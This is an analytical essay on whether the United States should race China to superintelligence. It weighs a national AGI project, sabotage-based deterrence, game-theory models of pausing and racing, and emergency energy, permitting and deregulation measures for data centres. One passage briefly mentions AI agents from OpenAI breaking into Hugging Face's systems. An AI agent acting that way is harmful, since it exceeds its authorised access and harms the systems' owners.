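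Aschenbrenner's account of dictatorship strengthens this objection. He worries that a dictator with superintelligence could command perfectly obedient robot soldiers and never fear a coup. But he also relies on officers refusing illegal orders as one of the checks in the American system, and an elected president with robot soldiers wouldn't need those officers. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Deciding on those principles would take time and public debate, which a secret, hurried project would have little of.

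A company with the same system could threaten democracy too, so the objection to a national project is not a reason to think private ownership is safer. It applies to anyone building superintelligence quickly and in secret.

### What if the advantage is smaller?

Katzke and Futerman's critique relies on an assumption of the view it criticizes, so it is only as strong as that assumption. They agree that if AI improves military power gradually, other states can keep up by developing and adopting it themselves. A country might even gain more by using AI throughout its economy than by inventing the best model.

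| | Sudden and decisive advantage | Large but gradual advantage | Ordinary technological lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for rivals to attack | Strong, with little time to act | Weaker at any one moment, but with more time to react | Little more than in any rivalry |
| Loss of control | Could threaten everyone, with little time to correct mistakes | Still serious, with more time to correct mistakes | Depends on what the system can do and where people use it |
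| Concentration of power at home | Extreme | Still serious | Mainly surveillance and political influence |
| Reason to race | Strong | Moderate, because rivals can catch up | Weak |

The argument about war weakens fastest. Suppose China believes that a strike would cut an American project's chance of success by 50 percentage points but carry a 20% risk of nuclear war. If China thinks an American success would be as bad as nuclear war, the strike looks worthwhile. If it thinks success would be only a fifth as bad, the strike would justify at most a 10% risk of nuclear war, half the risk it carries. With these invented numbers, China would attack only if it considered an American success at least 40% as bad as nuclear war.

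The danger at home would remain even if AGI brought only a modest military advantage. A system far too weak to disarm China might still let a government watch every citizen or replace officials who would have refused an order. Loss of control doesn't require military dominance either, since a system could do great harm through hacking alone. Assuming a modest advantage avoids the trap by weakening the reason for attacking, but it also removes most of the case for a crash programme.

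Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race: the United States might lose it, it might lead to war, or humans might lose control of the result. In their account, fear could start a war even if superintelligence wouldn't actually be decisive. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles and aircraft, so both sides might believe they would win. Hackers might secretly have disabled some of a country's defences before a confrontation began. And a government that feared a first strike might hand launch decisions to AI, much as the Soviet Union partly automated its own with the "dead hand" system.

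Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would deliberately attack an AI project. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, or if a race made it harder to contain a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

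So the rational, well-informed government in *The Manhattan Trap* may be more dangerous in this respect than a complacent one. But Rendall and colleagues point out that complacency is also risky, because officials who don't believe in superintelligence will underestimate the chance of losing control of it.

### Deterrence instead of a project

Some people who take superintelligence just as seriously want to prevent a race by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect a bid for AI dominance to provoke rivals, and propose a system of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each power would know that if it tried to build superintelligence alone, others would sabotage the attempt, first by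 hacking and if necessary by attacking its data centres.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could still retaliate. But nuclear retaliation comes after an attack that nobody could miss, while sabotage would have to come before the rival finished, when its intentions and progress were still uncertain. A government that acted too early might start a war over an ordinary data centre, and one that waited too long might face the system it was trying to prevent.

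The sabotage would also have to do enough damage. A cyberattack that delayed a project by three months would reverse a two-month lead but hardly affect a two-year one. Deterrence might therefore be weakest against a country that was far ahead, which is the case rivals would fear most.

Rendall and colleagues cite Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr's RAND commentary on the proposal as part of a disagreement over whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. They also draw on a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash in doubting that either superpower would go to war over the other's AI. If these doubts are right, the threat of sabotage may not be credible enough to deter anyone.

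Katzke and Futerman's case against a national project and the case for deterrence both rely on the threat that China could and would stop an American project. If that threat is real, the project is reckless and deterrence might work. Without it, both cases are weaker, because deterrence fails and the project has a better chance of finishing. Supporters of a project would still have to answer the arguments about loss of control and about power at home.

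### One project or several companies?

Gan's model of racing companies gives a rough idea of what a merger could achieve. A single project could choose the slow pace of the best common rule, because it would have no rivals and would bear all the harm from a disaster. But if a merger replaced three companies with two equally matched states with the same incentives as the companies, the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53%.

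States might have worse incentives than companies. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, greater enmity can cancel out the benefit of a longer lead. If merging American companies' efforts into one project doubled the American lead but made each side think the other's victory twice as bad, the project would be no more careful than the companies were before. Calling it a Manhattan Project could easily increase enmity that much.

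Centralising AGI development would leave a government with fewer sites to protect from spies, but Katzke and Futerman note that a centralised project is also more vulnerable to a single military attack. They add that strict surveillance might deter some of the best researchers from joining.

A merger could also make mistakes harder to find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could compare their hacking incidents in 2026, but a secret project would have no competitors to learn from, and outside evaluators would probably find it harder to get access. But companies can check each other's power only while they remain fairly evenly matched. If one pulled far ahead through recursive self-improvement, that check would disappear, and the government might have to take over in a hurry.

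A government could get many of the benefits without a merger. Its intelligence agencies could help companies protect their models, and a law could impose the same safety rules and speed limit on all of them. Officials could also prepare for an emergency takeover without starting one. Rendall and colleagues add that a country can share its alignment research even with an enemy, because no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

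Only a merger would pool the companies' chips and researchers to build the longest possible lead. The case for taking its extra risks therefore depends heavily on how close China is and whether China is trying to build AGI first.

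## Is the United States in a race with China that it must win?

People who say that the United States must win "the AI race" with China usually believe that China is trying to build AGI or superintelligence first, that it could succeed, and that the winner's advantage would last. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, but the Chinese government has not visibly made it a national goal. China is months behind the United States in published models and much further behind in computing power. Nobody knows how long a winner's advantage would last.

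American officials don't agree on what winning would mean either. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, people around President Biden came to believe that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Selling chips to China might serve Sacks's goal, but it would be strange in a race to superintelligence. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing.

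### What does China want?

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then, the Chinese government has published a great deal about using AI and very little about superintelligence. Its most comprehensive strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and is mainly meant to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and help with demographic problems.

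China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This may be less ambitious than it sounds in English, because the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country can gain a lot from electricity without having invented it, so officials who think of AI this way have less reason to risk everything to be first.

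In an article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that China is not racing towards AGI. They see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and write that most of the country's influential policy advisers are unconvinced that AGI is imminent. They think American companies are racing each other to AGI.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used Wu's announcement to argue against an American pause. Transformer describes Chinese spending on AGI as a fraction of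 what Western laboratories spend. That is clearly true of Zhipu, which has raised about $2 billion. Alibaba plans to spend much more, but still far less than the hundreds of billions that American companies are putting into data centres.

The companies' ambitions and the government's plans may both reflect a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on AGI and ever-larger models wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. China has strong industries and plenty of specialised data, which suit a strategy of wide adoption. But if a shortage of chips explains the strategy, a better supply could change it.

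The best reason not to rely on China's published plans is that a government can change its mind quickly or hide what it intends. The United States went from Einstein's letter to a full-scale atomic project in a little over two years. Even on the shortest AGI timelines, a Chinese decision in 2027 could matter.

China could hide a decision to race more easily than the huge project that would follow. Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power, and watching for one would take little effort. If the United States starts racing now in case China does so later, it could lead China to make that decision sooner.

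### Who promotes the idea of a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the stronger claim in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

*When the chips are down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China. The Transformer article, written by one of the co-authors, gives many of the paper's examples. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions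 on technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had a $249 million defence contract, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

These people stood to gain from the story, but they may also have believed it, as the Transformer article acknowledges. Dario Amodei has argued for export controls that other AI companies oppose. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that Altman and Amodei link a more democratic world to democracies building AGI first.

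The rivalry also has sources outside companies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) attributes a similar story largely to governments and policy commentators, who see AI as a matter of national security and ideological competition. Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier work was also more cautious. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about the effects of race rhetoric but thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announcement of its ambitions.

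The historian Niall Ferguson still considers the rivalry real. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. Countries can be in a race without superintelligence as the goal. They can compete hard over military drones, chip exports and robots while only one of them has companies spending heavily on AGI.

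Whoever promotes the story, China's plans and spending are better evidence about its aims than American companies' motives are.

### How far behind is China?

China's clearest weakness is computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

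The estimate compares two sites, so it doesn't give the ratio between the two countries. Some Chinese companies may also have Nvidia chips bought legally or obtained from smugglers. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang told senators on December 3 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintains that Nvidia has complied with export controls. His testimony doesn't establish how many chips have got through. A few thousand would help a laboratory with experiments but wouldn't close a gap of this size.

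Chinese companies are also learning to manage without Nvidia. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model for users is easier than training a new frontier model, so this doesn't show that Huawei's chips could support a race to AGI. But using them to run finished models could free other chips for training.

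China looks much closer when we compare models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest public American ones. If the gap is six months, and the length of task a model can manage doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the American models would manage tasks roughly three times as long. The true gap may be larger because the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, though Chinese laboratories may be holding models back too.

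A country can stay close behind the leader with much less computing power, because it already knows what is possible and can copy published methods. Overtaking the leader is harder, so on this evidence China could probably build AGI soon after the United States did, but would struggle to build it first unless it found a method that needed much less computing power, stole an American model or got far more chips.

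That weakens the claim that the United States can't afford any delay, provided that it can keep its models from being stolen.

### When does racing pay?

If China might race after all, whether the United States should race depends on how bad each outcome would be. Game theorists distinguish two similar situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races.

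Roussel and colleagues modelled two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If the states make the same choice and are equally capable, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one state races, it has an 82% chance of winning when small advantages matter a lot. But a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which harms both states.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest between two equally capable states. The scores are one state's expected payoffs, with winning safely worth 100 points and losing safely worth 0.

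| What happens | Loss of control costs 100 points: prisoner's dilemma | Loss of control costs 500 points: trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 |
| You race alone | 57 | 8 |
| Only your rival races | 6 | −43 |
| Both race | 28 | −33 |

When the penalty for loss of control is 100 points, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 57 points instead of 50 if the rival pauses, and 28 instead of 6 if the rival races. China's intentions therefore make no difference to the decision. Both states race and get 28 points each, when both could have had 50 by pausing.

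China's intentions matter a great deal when loss of control counts as a loss of 500 points. If China pauses, the United States would do 42 points worse by racing than by pausing, and if China races, the United States would do about 11 points worse by pausing than by racing. Pausing is therefore the better choice if the United States thinks China is more than 20% likely to pause. If loss of control counts as a loss of only 200 points, the game is still a trust dilemma, but pausing is the better choice only if the United States is at least 79% sure that China will pause too.

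### When would a moratorium be in a state's interest?

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's self-interest if losing control would do enough harm compared with the benefit of winning. How much harm is enough depends on how evenly matched the states are. The next table gives the thresholds from their formulas, again for a winner-takes-all contest, with the harm from losing control measured in the same points.

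| Result | Equally capable states | Leader has a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 160 | Below 100 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 160 to 890 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the weaker state races | Never | 100 to 370 |
| Both pause | Above 370 does not suffice; above 890 does | Above 370 |

A state with a strong lead can pause and still be likely to win, even if its rival doesn't pause. In the 90% example, pausing alone would lower the leader's chance of winning to 67%, and its own system would be safe. The weaker state has more reason to risk racing, because that is its best hope of catching up. If the United States is as far ahead as the data centres suggest, the model implies that China may be the one that needs persuading to pause.

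A moratorium is easier to sustain when states have less to gain from winning. If losing safely were worth 30 points instead of nothing, two equal states could sustain a pause once the harm from losing control reached about 80 points, instead of 160. Greater uncertainty about who would win also helps, because a small gain in speed is then less likely to decide the race. Doubling the model's uncertainty lowers the threshold for a joint pause to about 75 points, and lowers the level of harm at which a state should pause alone from 890 to about 220.

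In the model, a pause removes all risk of losing control, and one state still wins safely afterwards, so the pause is closer to slow and careful development than to a permanent ban. If systems built after a pause still carried a 5% risk, two equal states could sustain a pause only if the harm from losing control were about 200 points, rather than 160. The states also choose only once, and each acts as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections can push governments towards short-term choices, and that a real agreement might fail because neither side could check whether the other was complying.

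The decision to race depends most on how much worse it would be to lose control of AI than to lose to China, and nobody can measure that. An official who considers the two equally bad would put the difference at 0 and would always choose to race. An official who thinks loss of control would probably mean extinction might put it in the thousands, and would pause whatever China did. Much of the argument about whether America "must" win is a disagreement about this number.

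Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of the cost are rising. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, so the American government's view has not moved steadily in one direction. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That is a reason to check how they chose their evidence of rising concern, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

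### The Trump-Xi hotline

The two governments took a small step towards cooperation when President Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

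The White House announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology "Super Intelligence", in a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on that term. China's English version still uses "AI", so the name doesn't show that Beijing has started to treat superintelligence as a separate issue.

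A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington could use the hotline to explain what had happened and help stop the break-in. Both countries would benefit from this even if they were competing as hard as they could, so their willingness to set up a hotline is weak evidence that they would accept limits on what they build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

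The dialogue may become more important than the hotline. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Earlier in the year, Bessent had written that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. The contrast suggests that intentions can also change quickly in favour of cooperation.

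Talking helps more in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would pause if it were confident that the other would too. But a promise to pause isn't enough, because a state that secretly planned to race would make the same promise as an honest one. In the trust dilemma above, getting its rival to pause would raise its own score from −33 to 8. Each side would therefore need some way to check what the other was doing.

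The two governments plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which could eventually help them agree on what to check. On November 12, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the hotline as still under development.

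## How has AI competition been used to speed up data centres, power and deregulation?

Whether or not China is racing to build AGI, American officials have cited competition in AI as a reason to build data centres faster, keep old power plants running and challenge state AI laws. Most of these measures affect how quickly companies can get buildings and electricity, not how they test AI models. The main exception is the campaign against state laws, because some of those laws require developers to plan for catastrophic risks.

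### How an emergency changes the rules

Suppose a company wants to build a gas plant for a data centre on a site that includes a wetland. It normally has to apply for a federal permit, then wait while officials study the likely damage and take public comments. It may also need approval from state regulators for the plant and from the local council for the site. This can take years, and opponents can challenge the result in court.

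An emergency claim moves some decisions about energy projects to the president or a cabinet secretary. The law in general still applies, but officials can use existing emergency powers to approve a project before finishing the environmental study, shorten the time for public comment, or overrule a state. In April 2025, for example, the Interior Department introduced emergency reviews for energy projects that take about 14 days instead of up to a year, or about 28 days instead of two years for larger projects. Opponents can still sue, but the plant may be running by the time a judge rules.

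Congress and federal agencies designed most of these powers for wars, storms and floods. Utilities can foresee much of the demand from data centres, but even a foreseeable shortage can look like an emergency if AGI might arrive before a normal review ends.

### What the orders contain

On January 20, 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency in the White House's *Executive Order 14156* (2025). Three days later he told the World Economic Forum that the United States would need to double its energy supply for AI to become as big as he wanted, and that he would use the emergency to get power plants approved quickly. He renewed the emergency a year later, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026).

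Trump's later orders mention AI explicitly. They include *Strengthening the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid*, from April 2025, and *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, from that July. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users.

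| Measure | Legal power | What it skips, shortens or removes | Words about AI or rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy emergency, January 2025 | National Emergencies Act | Normal procedures for wetland permits and endangered species | "the next generation of technology" |
| Grid order, April 2025 | Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | The process for ordering power plants to run | "the expansion of artificial intelligence data centers" |
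| Data centre order, July 2025 | Ordinary environmental and land laws | Environmental reviews of individual projects | "vault the United States further into the lead" |
| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | The president's control of federal lawsuits and grants | State AI rules, if the lawsuits succeed | "a race with adversaries for supremacy" |
| Grid connection orders, June 2026 | Section 206 of the Federal Power Act | The wait for a grid connection | "leading the global race on artificial intelligence" |

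None of these phrases mentions China or gives a date for AGI. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published the same day as the July order, is more direct about China. Its main title is *Winning the Race*, and it contrasts America's stagnant energy capacity with China's rapid construction. The July order carries out the plan's infrastructure section, as Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) explains.

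### The coal plant that could not close

Section 202(c) lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during a war or another emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity. Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, has used it to stop old plants from closing.

The longest dispute is over the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on May 31, 2025. The regional grid operator had approved the closure in March 2022 after finding that it would cause no reliability problem, according to POWER, a trade magazine. Michigan's regulators had approved the closure too. Eight days before the closing date, Wright ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days.

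Wright had some evidence that the grid was under strain. The body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid had warned of an "elevated risk" of shortfalls in the region when demand was high. The grid operator then issued alerts on at least 40 of 69 days that summer. But an alert doesn't show that a shortfall occurred, and the operator had known about the planned closure for three years.

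Canary Media reports that Wright has often cited demand from AI data centres to justify such orders. By the spring of 2026 the orders covered six plants with a combined capacity of about 4,300 megawatts, and the department had renewed every order that expired, according to Utility Dive.

On September 11, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 3–0 that the first Campbell order was unlawful. In the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), Judge Pillard wrote that section 202(c) applies only when a shortage threatens substantial harm and calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. For almost a century, states have decided which power plants to build and close. Earlier energy secretaries had used section 202(c) for short crises, such as blackouts after extreme weather. The judges also warned that the department's broad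 reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

A forecast that AI will need more electricity in a few years does not meet this test, because states can plan for the extra demand. A forecast of AGI in 2028 might make the need more urgent, but officials would also have to show that this plant's electricity would affect the outcome.

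Wright issued a seventh order for Campbell two months after the ruling. The order runs until February 12, 2027, more than 20 months after the plant was due to close. The Department of Energy's announcement, *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), cites winter storms and doesn't mention AI.

Consumers Energy had spent more than $300 million by November on keeping the Michigan coal plant open, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. Closing it was part of a plan to save customers $600 million by 2040. Electricity customers across the Midwest will pay for the Energy Department's orders even if courts overturn them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026). The article argues that the orders look more like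 support for the coal industry than emergency measures.

### Federal land and environmental reviews

The July 2025 order covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that support them. A project can qualify if its sponsor has committed $500 million or if one of four cabinet secretaries has chosen it.

The order relies on ordinary laws rather than emergency powers, but it shortens environmental reviews in several ways. Agencies can create more "categorical exclusions", which exempt types of work that normally do little harm. Officials must also presume that federal funding below half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a review. A $2 billion data centre could therefore receive $900 million in federal loans without the loans triggering a review, though it might still need one for another reason, such as a wetland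 permit. Wildlife officials would assess common construction work once for the next ten years, rather than project by project.

Trump also told agencies to offer federal land, including space on military bases. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, among them Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the original Manhattan Project.

Six days before he left office, President Biden had already ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres. His order required developers to supply clean power and work with the government to evaluate the national-security risks of the models on those sites. Trump revoked that order in July, and his new order did not require model testing. Faster construction did not make it necessary to drop the evaluations, since Biden's order had required them while offering land and quicker permits.

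### The queue for the grid

A new data centre can wait years for a grid connection. In October 2025 Wright asked FERC by letter to speed up connections for users of more than 20 megawatts. He relied on section 403 of the law that created his department, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025) calls a seldom-used power. Wright wanted final action by April 30, 2026, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025).

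FERC acted seven weeks after that deadline and used a different legal power. It gave the six regional grid operators 60 days to justify or change their rules, and told them to prevent data centres from shifting costs onto other customers. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this was less than the administration had wanted.

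The new rules have come slowly. PJM, the largest of the six operators, proposed to cut off large users during shortages if they hadn't added enough new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed to study new users and new power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

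PYMNTS's *FERC Orders Grid Operators to Fast-Track Data Center Connections* (2026) points out that faster connections also do little about the shortage of electricity. At the end of 2023, the power plants waiting to connect had more capacity than all the plants then operating in the United States combined. If data centres move through the queue faster than power plants do, more customers will compete for the same supply.

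### The campaign against state AI laws

Overriding state AI laws could affect safety more directly than faster construction does. California and New York both require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Congress had passed nothing comparable when the campaign against state laws began.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, presented it as a way to beat China. The Senate tried tying the ban to federal broadband money, but on July 1 it removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1.

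Short timelines were an argument against the ten-year ban. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that the ban was far too blunt because AI could change the world within two years. The ban would have lasted until 2035 and covered the dates by which Legg and Hassabis expect AGI. Anyone who shared those forecasts and supported the ban had to trust Congress to act in time or believe that AGI needed no special rules.

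Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House returned to the idea in the AI Action Plan, which recommends steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules. Supporters then failed to get a ban into the annual defence bill. On December 11, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He created a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

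Trump wrote that American companies could win only if they were free from "cumbersome regulation". But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so he needs judges to strike it down, states to give way to keep their grants, or Congress to override it.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard for AI. Debate continued into October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

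A single national law has advantages. A model works the same way in Texas as in California, and 50 sets of rules could be a heavy burden for a small company. A federal safety law could also bind every American developer. But Congress would have to pass the new safety rules at the same time as it overrode the state laws. If it removed the state laws first, developers would have fewer duties and could argue for years about what should replace them.

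### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 2024. On its website the company boasts that others had told it the job would take 24 months, and that it took four. The local grid couldn't supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

A company normally needs a permit under the Clean Air Act before it builds a large source of pollution. The permit limits emissions and requires pollution controls, and the public can comment on a draft. xAI ran the Memphis turbines without a permit, arguing that they were temporary, and local officials accepted this. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. In July the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. By then xAI had been running turbines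 for about a year near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had a lot of heavy industry.

The company used the same method for its next data centre, Colossus 2, but put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens enforce the law. It accuses xAI of unlawfully installing and running dozens of turbines, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*.

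Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged annual pollution at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. (xAI is now part of SpaceX.) Federal law generally treats a new source of 250 tons a year as a major one.

The Justice Department sided with xAI, asking to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it, as Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* reports. Judge Debra Brown let the department join but ruled in October 2026 that it couldn't end the case on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). In its statement *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), Earthjustice, which opposes the turbines, calls citizen suits a backstop for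 when regulators fail to act, but they would be a weak one if the government could cancel them.

xAI also appealed to national security. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), the company told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok, its AI model, to choose targets. If that is true, a sudden shutdown could do harm. But xAI might be able to run Grok with fewer turbines, better pollution controls or computers elsewhere, so the military's needs don't automatically justify every turbine at Southaven.

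On October 30, Brown refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that the NAACP was entitled to sue and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution rules. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

xAI didn't need anyone to declare an emergency. It relied on a disputed exemption and built before a court could rule on it. If the NAACP wins, a judge can order xAI to stop or pay a penalty, but the neighbours will already have breathed the pollution.

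### How much of this does the race require?

Supporters have good reason to worry about electricity. American companies can buy the advanced chips that China lacks, but they may have to wait years for enough electricity to run them. If the United States leads mainly because it has more computing power, a shortage of electricity is one of the most likely ways for it to lose that lead.

Faster construction is no reason to weaken model testing. xAI says it saved 20 months on construction in Memphis, while cutting a four-week safety test to one week saves three weeks. A developer that gained 20 months this way could spend an extra month on tests and still be 19 months ahead of its old schedule. If every rival gained the same 20 months, each could spend one of them on safety without falling behind.

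Some of the measures also suit other goals better than they suit an AI race. Trump's emergency order defines energy to include coal, oil, gas, uranium and flowing water, but not wind or sunlight. Developers can often build solar farms faster than gas or nuclear plants, so a government that mainly wanted more electricity for AI before 2028 would have little reason to exclude solar. In August 2026 Trump declared another emergency, over foreign grid equipment. Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux* explains that he restricted purchases of a broad range of it. The restrictions may protect the grid from sabotage, but they could also slow new connections.

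The July order applies to data centres that run finished models for customers as well as those that train new ones. Many of these centres will be used to answer office workers' questions or generate advertisements. Supporters can reply that this business pays for frontier research. Even so, a company that wants to sell more chatbot subscriptions has no better claim to skip an environmental review than a steelmaker does.

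None of the construction measures favours careful developers, because faster permits help every developer in the country. xAI built unusually fast, and it received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index. Officials could use fast permits to support safety by offering them only to developers that accept outside evaluations, as Biden's order did for federal land.

### Voters against data centres

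In September 2026, on the day he announced a voluntary safety accord with AI companies, Trump said a community would oppose data centres only if it wanted to "end up being backwards and poor", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Five weeks later, on November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count, and nearly all the results went against the industry. The news organisation Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

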